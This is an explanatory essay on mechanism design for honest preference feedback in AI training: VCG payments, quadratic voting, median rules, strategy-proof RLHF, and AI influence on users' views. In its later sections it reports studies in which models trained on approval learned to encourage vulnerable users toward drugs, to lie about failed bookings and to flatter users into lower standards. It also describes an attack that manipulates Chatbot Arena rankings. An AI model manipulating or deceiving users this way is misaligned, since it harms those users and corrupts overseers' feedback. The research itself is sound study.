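Researchers in France have tested score ballots, which they call evaluative voting, alongside real elections. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* reports that they invited about 5,000 voters in three cities during the 2012 presidential election, and 2,340 took part. The scales included 0 or 1, −1 to 1, 0 to 2, and 0 to 20. In *Yes, grading scales matter!*, Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim found that more voters avoided extreme grades when the scale was longer. This would not happen if everyone exaggerated as much as possible, because they would use only the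 ends of any scale.

This suggests many people don't fully exaggerate when they have nothing to gain. The experimental ballots had no effect on who became president, so they can't show what people would do if their scores counted. The grades also weren't a simple measure of strength of preference. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues found that the 2012 results on different scales were not linear transformations of one another, partly because negative grades hurt some candidates more than others.

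Voters in real elections are more willing to vote strategically. Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated in 2013 that between 63% and 85% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voted for someone other than their favorite. In an ordinary election, strategic voters vote for their favorite if that candidate has a good chance of winning. Score voting gives them a reason to misreport much more often, because even supporters of a leading candidate can gain by lowering a rival's score.

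The clearest evidence of misreporting on AI feedback platforms concerns deliberate attacks. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the anonymous model behind a Chatbot Arena response more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. Someone with a stake in the rankings could therefore manipulate them, but this is not evidence that ordinary users do.

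Paid annotators usually have less reason to misreport, because their pay doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves. Their honesty is therefore weak evidence that users will be honest when their ratings determine the answers they get.

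## Which mechanisms make honest reports of strength worthwhile?

Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems apply when people may hold any preferences and a report affects only which option wins. A designer who wants honest reports has to change one of these conditions, either by restricting which preferences people may hold or by adding something they value and can lose by exaggerating. Economists call this mechanism design, and An and Du argue that collecting feedback for AI is an example of it, because annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers.

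| Remedy | What it adds or restricts |
|---|---|
| Payments | Adds money, and assumes a dollar is always worth the same to a given person |
| Quadratic voting | Adds a rising price for votes, in money or credits |
| Linked decisions | Adds other decisions on which people could have used their influence |
| Median rule | Restricts preferences to those with a single peak along a line |
| Outside evidence | Adds fines that depend on a signal people can't control |

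### Paying for one's effect on others

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known payment rule between 1961 and 1973. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule picks the option with the highest total reported value, x*, and charges each person the loss that their report causes everyone else:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

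Here v_j(x) is the amount of money that person j says option x is worth to them. Suppose the scores of the three voters in the previous section are dollars:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 10 |

B wins. Without voter 2, A would have won by 14 to 12, so voter 2 pays $2. Voters 1 and 3 pay nothing, because B would still have won if either one had been absent. Voter 1 could make A win by lowering B's score. But A is worth $10 to the other two voters and B is worth $15, so voter 1 would pay $5 to gain $3.

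Honesty is always best because the first term of the formula depends only on other people's reports, so a person can't change it. What the person gets from the winning option, minus the payment, equals the whole group's total minus that term. Each person therefore does best when the rule finds the highest total, and an honest report lets it do so. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude this, because an outcome now includes everyone's payments and the rule relies on people always preferring to pay less.

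People don't have to name amounts. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) considers an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating or laundry. Households choose between pairs of schedules, and the planner uses these choices to estimate each household's costs and calculate VCG payments. Quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the most a household can gain by choosing falsely. The proof assumes that the planner knows how noisy each household's choices are. If a household chooses twice as consistently as the planner thinks, its costs will look twice as large as they are.

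### Which rules can payments make truthful?

In 1979 Roberts proved that payments can support only one family of rules. If there are at least three options, each option can win, and people may value the options at any amounts, a rule can be made truthful only if it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x) + c(x)$$

The weights w_i can't be negative, and the designer must fix them and the bonuses c(x) before anyone reports. The designer can therefore give poorer users more weight if income records are available, or add a bonus for an option that respects a right. Dictatorship is the special case in which only one person has a positive weight.

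Maximin is not in this family, as Ann and Ben's case shows. Option x gives them 9 and 2, and option y gives them 4 and 5, so maximin picks y. If Ann's values were 3 and 1 instead, the minimums would be 2 and 1, and maximin would pick x. Ann's payment for each option can depend only on Ben's report, since otherwise she would misreport to lower it. For Ann to report honestly when her values are 9 and 4, x must cost her at least $5 more than y. For her to report honestly when they are 3 and 1, x can cost her at most $2 more. No prices satisfy both conditions, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off user can't rely on payments to keep reports of strength honest.

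Several research teams have adapted these payments to language models. Haoran Sun and colleagues (2024) let groups submit their own reward models and trained the language model on a weighted sum of them, using payments of the type that Roberts's theorem allows. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which bidders pay for influence over each word a model writes. It assumes only that each bidder prefers combined word probabilities closer to their own model's. Payments can make bids truthful if and only if a higher bid always moves the combined probabilities closer to those of the bidder's model.

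An AI also can't compare every possible answer, so it may miss the one with the highest total. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the VCG rule to advertisers who compete to shape a chatbot's answer. If the search comes within ε of the best total, advertisers still have little incentive to lie. However, an honest advertiser may lose as much as ε by taking part, and the platform may have to contribute as much as ε per advertiser.

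### What payments cost

The VCG rule measures everything in dollars, so it favors the rich. It also fails if the value of a dollar depends on how much money a person has left. Someone with $50 can't credibly offer $500, however much an answer matters to them.

Colluding voters can change the result without paying anything. Suppose two more voters join the three above, and each values C at $1 and the other options at nothing. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by $22 to $12. If both newcomers claim that C is worth $100 to them, C wins by $210 to $22. Neither pays, because C would still have won by $110 to $22 if only one of them had voted. On an AI platform, one person with two accounts could do the same.

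The money also has to leave the group. If the three original voters split voter 2's $2 equally, voter 1 could increase their share by reporting 11 for A instead of 10, because B would still win but voter 2 would owe $3. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the VCG rule "burns" such money if there is no outsider to receive it, and that a refund keeps people honest only if it doesn't depend on their own report. The paper uses a language model to search for refund formulas that return as much of the money as possible.

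### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted since the 2010s, lets people buy votes at a rising price. One vote costs $1, two cost $4, three cost $9, and k votes cost k². Suppose someone would gain v if their side won a choice between two options, and each extra vote has a chance q of changing the result. Buying k votes is worth qvk and costs k², so the person should buy votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth:

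$$qv = 2k \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{qv}{2}$$

If q is the same for everyone, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to the strength of their preference. Other pricing rules don't have this property. At a fixed price per vote, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford. If k votes cost k³, the number bought would rise only with the square root of v.

In the previous section, 60% of people preferred A by 2 points and 40% preferred B by 5, and A won when everyone exaggerated. With quadratic voting, each B supporter buys two and a half times as many votes as each A supporter, so B wins by 200 to 120. The method isn't strategy-proof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on a person's estimate of q. Steven Lalley and Weyl proved that, under certain assumptions about what people know of each other, the resulting welfare loss disappears as the group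 grows.

Collusion is a problem here too. One person pays $100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only $10 in total, so a developer would need to stop people from opening extra accounts. Richer people can also afford more votes.

Most trials avoid the wealth problem by giving everyone an equal budget of artificial credits to spend across several issues. Suppose Ann has 100 credits and cares about two issues, with strengths of 3 and 4. If her votes are equally likely to be decisive on both, she should cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, using 36 and 64 credits. If Ben's strengths are 30 and 40, he will also cast 6 and 8. Credits therefore show only how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, and they give everyone an equal say. The result also depends on which issues are listed, because adding one that matters only to Ann leaves her with fewer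 votes for the others.

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each had 100 credits to rank 107 spending bills. The trial showed that legislators could use the method, but it couldn't test their honesty because nobody knew how strong their preferences really were. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez used survey answers from Californians about four ballot propositions to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting produced higher average welfare than majority voting, though it sometimes let a minority win when the majority had more at stake. In a 2021 experiment, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues found that answers given with quadratic credits matched people's later donations better than answers on ordinary rating scales did. This is encouraging evidence for using credits in surveys, where respondents have little reason to lie, but weaker evidence for using them in votes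 that determine how an AI behaves.

### Limiting how often people can claim to care

An AI assistant may make thousands of decisions for the same people. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how a designer can use this repetition to encourage honest reports without payments. If the designer knows how often each person feels strongly, they can let that person claim a strong preference only that often.

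Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about every decision. For each of them, getting their way is worth 3 on half the decisions and 1 on the rest, independently of the other person. If the AI asks about each decision separately, both always claim to feel strongly and a coin toss decides, so each gets an average of 1. If each can claim to feel strongly about only half the decisions, a false claim uses up one that would be worth more on another decision. With honest claims, the person who cares more wins and a coin toss settles ties. Each then gets an average of 1.25, the highest average they can both get.

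With only two decisions, Ann may feel strongly about both and have to understate one. With 100 decisions, she will usually feel strongly about roughly 40 to 60, so she rarely has to misstate how strongly she feels. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports and the resulting loss shrink toward zero.

The quota works only if the designer is right about how often people feel strongly and people's utilities add up across decisions. If Ann feels strongly about 90% of decisions, her reports will leave out most of what she has at stake. The quota also doesn't show whether Ann's strong preferences are as strong as Ben's, so the designer has to supply that comparison in advance. An AI that handles requests one at a time also has to persuade people to save their claims for decisions that haven't come up yet.

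### Why the median resists exaggeration

When preferences are restricted to a certain form, a rule can encourage honesty without prices or quotas. Suppose five users share a chatbot, and their ideal answers are 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 words long. Each user's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that an answer gets worse for them as its length moves away from their ideal. If the chatbot uses the median, its answers are 200 words long. The user who wants 900 words can't change that by claiming to want 5,000, and could move the median only by claiming to want fewer than 200, which would make answers even shorter. If the chatbot used the average instead, that user could raise it from 350 words to 550 by claiming to want 1,900.

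In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that ask for each person's ideal point, treat people equally and are strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences. Each rule adds some fixed points, chosen in advance by the designer, to the reported points and takes the median of them all. For example, if the designer adds four votes for zero words to the five users' reports, the shortest ideal length wins.

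Setting answer length at the median of users' preferred lengths gives them no reason to lie about the length they want most, but it ignores how strongly they want it. The median minimizes total harm if every unwanted or missing word bothers everyone equally, but not if one user needs long answers much more than the others need short ones.

### Strategy-proof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. In the paper's setup, k annotators each compare n pairs of responses, and each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Annotators may answer as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average utility.

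Suppose annotator 1 cares only about the first of two features and annotator 2 only about the second. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, and response b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both are honest, a wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported total falls to 0.5 and b wins. Annotator 1's utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

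A single strategic annotator can do far more damage. Suppose ten annotators value response a at about 1 each and b at nothing, while an eleventh values b at 0.01 and a at nothing. Response b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to care about this feature ten times as much as the others care about anything, b wins narrowly, and true total utility falls from about 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a recent method that maximizes the sum of estimated utilities can lose almost all of the true utility this way. The example depends on one annotator claiming much stronger preferences than everyone else. Capping each annotator's influence would prevent it, but would also underweight people who really do have more at stake.

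Making the method fully strategy-proof can also reduce welfare. If every response has its own feature, annotators can hold any ranking, so a strategy-proof training method would also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By Gibbard's results, such a rule relies on dictators or fixed pairs of options, and a dictator may pass over a second choice that everyone shares, as in the previous section. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that any strategy-proof method with k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

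Their remedy, the Pessimistic Median algorithm, has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, considering every combination of weights within the margins.
3. Score each possible model using the least favorable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

The main assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers more formal without making them longer. Each feature can then be decided separately, as a choice of a point on a line. Honesty is every annotator's best strategy if the estimates are exact. When estimates come from a limited number of comparisons, errors can reverse the sign of a small weight, so an annotator may gain a little by lying. The gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the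 number of features, if each annotator's comparisons cover all the models that training might produce.

The welfare loss compared with the best model has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second, so if their number doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

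The algorithm gets honest reports by discarding most information about strength. Suppose three annotators give formality weights of +5, −1 and −1. The average is +1, so formal answers have higher total utility, but the algorithm uses the median, −1, and makes answers informal. When the developer can adjust features independently, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Its welfare guarantee depends on the median weight approaching the average as more people join. That happens if weights are spread symmetrically, but if preferences stayed in these proportions, the median would remain −1 however many people joined.

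The median is also a poor choice if annotators differ in accuracy rather than values. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform such as the navigation app Waze, where some workers judge more accurately than others. It proves that the median keeps making avoidable errors even if everyone is honest, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate worker.

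Wojtowicz and colleagues identify conditions under which even ordinary RLHF is strategy-proof. The model must choose between two responses to each prompt, training must use the same mix of prompts as deployment, and annotators must always pick the response they prefer. The trained model then gives people the same expected utility as letting a random annotator decide each prompt, so a false pick can only make a worse response more likely. If how often annotators pick a response instead reflects how strongly they prefer it, they always gain by exaggerating. For example, an annotator with a slight preference might honestly pick the preferred response only 60% of the time, but picking it every time would shift the model further in their favor.

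Deciding each prompt by a vote is also strategy-proof in this setting. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting random annotators decide can lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a minority cares much more than the majority. The loss was limited on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But they inferred how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, which may hide the cases where a minority has the most at stake.

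### Checking reports against other evidence

Developers can also check an annotator's answers against information the developers already have. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and judging their feedback by which response they prefer. This can detect careless clicking, but it would also count against someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

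*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests older methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Such payments suit hired annotators who care only about their pay. A user who also cares how the model behaves may give up a small reward and answer dishonestly to influence the model.

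A stronger check uses evidence about each person's own values. Krajbich et al. (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tested one on groups that had to decide whether to fund a project. The experimenters gave each participant a high value for the project ($8–10) or a low one ($0–2), and the project cost $5 per person. Participants saw their value while lying in a brain scanner, then reported it as high or low. The group funded the project if the reported values added up to more than its cost. A computer program guessed each person's value from the scan, and the guess affected their tax:

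| | Scan suggests high | Scan suggests low |
|---|---|---|
| Reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

The group then shared any surplus or deficit equally. If the program is right 60% of the time, someone with a high value pays $7 on average if they report honestly and $10 if they lie. Someone with a low value breaks even on average if they report honestly and pays $10 if they lie. Honesty is better for both as long as the program is right more than about 55% of the time.

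Participants reported honestly in nearly every round, and the groups achieved 93% of the best possible gain. Economists had proved that no mechanism based on reports alone can always fund the right projects, keep everyone honest, balance its budget and leave nobody worse off for taking part. The best mechanism that met the last three conditions would have achieved 23% of that gain.

The program was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have done no better than chance. Participants had been told it was about 60% accurate, and their own guess was 64%. Their belief in the scanner and instructions explaining why honesty was in their interest kept them honest. The experiment also had only two possible values, and the experimenters knew the right answer because they had assigned it.

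### Could an AI's predictions replace the scanner?

The evidence doesn't have to come from a brain. Krajbich (2011) proves that any sufficiently informative signal can support such a mechanism if people have a limited number of possible values and care only about their average payoff. One method charges people the squared difference between their report m and a signal s. If the signal is right on average, a person with value v expects to pay

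$$\mathbb{E}[(s-m)^2] = (v-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

which is lowest when m equals v. The method returns what others pay on average, so honest people don't lose by it on average.

In one experiment, 30 students had values from 1 to 20 for a shared project, and a computer checked their reports using a random number within 10 of each person's true value. Students understated their values by 5.5 on average without this check and by 0.02 with it. Total earnings rose from 88% of the maximum to almost 100%. An AI that predicted people's values from their past conversations could provide a similar check, and its predictions wouldn't have to be accurate enough to replace people's reports.

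However, the computer in the experiment knew everyone's true value. An AI would have to learn what a strong preference looks like from earlier reports, and if people exaggerated those, it would learn to expect exaggeration. Brain data may not solve this outside the laboratory. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* found no clear correlation between what people said environmental projects were worth to them and activity in the brain areas associated with value.

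People must also be unable to see or influence the prediction before they report. In the scanner game, someone with a high value who knew that the program had guessed low would receive $20 by lying and pay $16 by being honest. If users can guess what an AI expects of them, it is safest for them to report that, and the reports add nothing to the predictions. Users could also influence the predictions by acting in everyday conversations as if they cared more than they do. Krajbich notes that signals based on behavior or demographic data would therefore "have to be collected covertly", so users could not consent to the monitoring or contest its results.

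Prediction errors would also affect some people more than others. An honest person pays a large fine whenever the prediction is wrong, so people whose tastes are unusual for their age or income would be fined most often. If predictions for some group were less than 55% accurate under the scanner game's taxes, the group's members with high values would do better by lying.

Weaker signals require larger fines. To save money, Krajbich suggests checking only a random share of people and raising the payments to match, but checking one person in ten would turn a $30 fine into $300. In another of Krajbich's experiments, the signal was right 80% of the time, yet 22% of participants voted against using the mechanism when they had a low value. Caltech reported that Rangel, one of the researchers behind the scanner study, has imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new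 highway instead of holding a vote. People would then be unable to misreport what they want, but they also couldn't correct a wrong reading of it.

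## Can the AI change the answers it collects?

Taxes and prices can give people a reason to report honestly, but this works only if people already have an answer to report. An AI can change the answer by asking for it, because the form of a question can create a preference that the person did not have. An AI can also persuade people while it interviews them. An AI rewarded in training for satisfying users may learn to make them easier to satisfy.

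### Questions that create their own answers

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Neither answer is obviously the true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators also make up many of their judgments on the spot, especially about contested values. They think preferences are more stable when one response is clearly better. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

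Irrelevant numbers can affect how much people say they would pay. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Later experiments by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects.

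The number labels on a scale can also change people's answers. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported a German survey about success in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves at the midpoint or below, but only 13% did so when the same 11 steps ran from −5 to 5.

Wording can also influence simple choices between options. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested questions that favored different models of how people judge behavior. Changing only the question brought people's choices closer to the model the researchers picked. This makes the data easier to interpret, but it also means the developer has partly decided what people prefer.

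### Are numbers easier to shift than choices?

Suppose Ann prefers x to y by 3 points, and an interview lowers that difference by 1. She now reports a strength of 2 but still chooses x. Any shift changes the strength she reports, but the interview would have to lower the difference by more than 3 points to make her choose y.

Comparisons between people are even more vulnerable to distortion, because an interview that inflated all of Ann's numbers would give her more weight without changing any of her choices. Her choices also can't confirm what she says about her capabilities, which include options she never takes.

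The experiment with social security numbers fits this argument, because the digits changed the prices but more than 95% of students still valued the cordless keyboard above a simpler trackball. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy on a seven-point scale before and after a short conversation with an AI. Afterward, 30.1% gave a different rating, but only 13.8% had moved between supporting, opposing and neutral. The gap is partly arithmetic, since anyone who moves between these positions also changes their rating.

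An AI that tries to persuade people can still change their choices. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked one of five books, and in the most effective condition 61.1% picked the sponsored one, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

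The petition study also found no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behavior, so a single shift in strength of preference can't explain both. Small pushes seem to change plain choices less than numerical answers, but a developer can't assume that choices are safe from influence. None of these experiments included questions about capabilities, so the claim about them rests only on the argument.

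### Persuasion during an interview

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with UK policies, the AI systems shifted people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Some of this influence probably lasts, since in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

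Those systems had instructions to persuade, which an interviewer would not have. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested what happens without them. In their experiment with 616 people, some talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded their own views. On an 11-point scale, opinions shifted as follows relative to the control group:

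| Instruction to the AI | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 toward "too far" |
| No stance | 0.37 toward "not far enough" |

The AI's flattery was not measurably linked to how much people's opinions changed, but it made them feel that the AI agreed with them. People's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence that an interviewer hasn't changed their views. The study covers one topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired.

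*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six newer models as discussion partners on 65 policy proposals with 4,088 Americans. A control group chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average shifts tended to match those in earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read balanced material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. But the AI conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale.

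An AI that only asks questions may have less influence on where people end up. Li and colleagues assigned 1,173 people to seven minutes with such an AI, a written reflection exercise or an unrelated video, and then to discussions in groups of three:

| | AI questions | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched sides before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
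| Average total movement by the end (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The AI's questions mostly led people to reconsider sooner. But if an AI recorded answers right after its questions, with no group discussion afterwards, it would record them when its influence is greatest.

AI mediators also change people's views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups, and reports that using it left groups less divided. The system's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many members held them, but drafts revised after members' criticism gave minority views more weight.

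### When changing people pays

Suppose Ann asks an AI for help with her writing in two sessions and rates each one. The AI can offer careful criticism or empty praise, and praise lowers her standards from then on. Her ratings are:

| | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with high standards | 6 | 4 |
| Ann with low standards | 7 | 10 |

She starts with high standards. An AI that maximizes her total rating solves

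$$\max_{a_1,a_2}\; R_{\theta_1}(a_1)+R_{\theta_2}(a_2)$$

where a is what the AI does in a session, θ is Ann's standards at the time, and R is her rating. Criticizing twice earns 6 + 6 = 12. Praising twice earns 4 + 10 = 14, and mixing the two earns at most 11. The AI therefore does best by lowering her standards, although at the outset she would have rated two sessions of praise at only 8. Ann reports honestly throughout, so fines for false reports wouldn't help.

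The advantage grows with time because praise loses 2 points in the first session but gains 4 in every later one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for cases where an AI can change a person once and permanently. If the changed person would give higher long-run average ratings than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that maximizes ratings over a long enough period will change them.

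An AI that adds up several people's utilities could also raise the total by making Ann feel more strongly about things it already gives her. This would give her more weight against Ben.

### What training on user feedback has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

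Evidence from real products is milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live test, the version that gave this goal the most weight received 28% more Love reactions, but its tone became more bubbly and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training too hard for Love reactions produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

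*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs or hand over decisions about their own values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. These data can't show whether the AI's behavior caused the approval.

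These findings make it likely that rewarding approval changes how an AI behaves, sometimes against users' interests. They don't show that real users' standards fell, as Ann's do in the example. A developer would have to follow the same people over time to find that out.

### Which preferences should count?

If an AI can change what Ann wants, someone must decide which version of her judges the result. Here are the totals for her two sessions under four standards:

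| Preferences that judge both sessions | Criticism twice | Praise twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | 12 | 14 |
| Those she ends up with | 12 | 20 |
| Those she started with | 12 | 8 |
| Those she would have had without the AI | 12 | 8 |

The last row assumes that her standards would not have changed on their own.

If an AI is judged by people's later preferences, it can win approval by manipulating those preferences. Judging it by their earlier preferences prevents that here, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this can trap people. If someone begins therapy with unhealthy beliefs, a chatbot that serves those beliefs will keep reinforcing them. Relying on earlier preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an AI that followed his original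 wish would keep pushing him to write.

The AI could use the preferences people would have had without it. This allows for natural growth, but nobody can observe those preferences, and the approach gives a tutor or therapist no credit for improving someone's judgment. A stricter rule forbids any influence on preferences, which may leave the AI with little it can do.

Carroll and colleagues also consider having the AI look only one step ahead. This would protect Ann, because praise scores lower in the first session, but not someone who enjoys clickbait immediately and regrets it later. Choosing one version of a person as the correct judge requires a value judgment about who they should be. Another proposal allows only policies that every possible version of the person prefers to having no AI. If Bob hates conspiracy theories now but would love them after enough exposure, the only policy that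 passes is to do nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging how people's views change rather than which views they end up with. They use deliberative polls as a benchmark because people can accept a fair process without agreeing on its outcome. But organizers choose the briefing materials, and an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

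*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that an AI follow norms for its social role, agreed on by the people it affects. For an interviewer, these norms could include a ban on leading questions. Agreeing on norms is itself a social choice problem, though people who want different outcomes may find it easier to agree on how an interviewer should behave.

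### Safeguards

A simple way to reduce an AI's influence is to limit how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, to the still considerable level of debaters who had trained against it. A developer can measure the remaining influence by asking people's opinions before and after an interview and comparing the change with that of a control group who talked about something else.

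Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions, varying their wording and randomizing the order of options. Averaging answers across several wordings cancels biases in opposite directions, but not a bias that all the wordings share. It also doesn't reveal when two people consistently understand "helpful" differently. Discarding inconsistent answers excludes the views of people who are torn.

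Another safeguard is to separate the system that asks from the one that training optimizes. Williams and colleagues tried a weaker measure, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings now learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, found that models of user approval were unsuitable for direct training, partly because users often click thumbs-up during friendly goodbyes. The developers used these models only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, which reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it. Full separation would remove the incentive to change people's opinions but might not prevent such changes, since GPT-4o shifted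 opinions even when it had no stance to promote.

People can also review what an AI has recorded about them. In Habermas Machine groups, members approved more strongly of the AI's statements after it revised them in response to their criticism. Asking people only to confirm a record is less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and people failed to notice 91% of the time. The page showed only that response, so a review that displays both might catch more errors. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a false record of their choice later made choices that matched it. If a person confirms a preference that an AI misrecorded, they may come to hold it.
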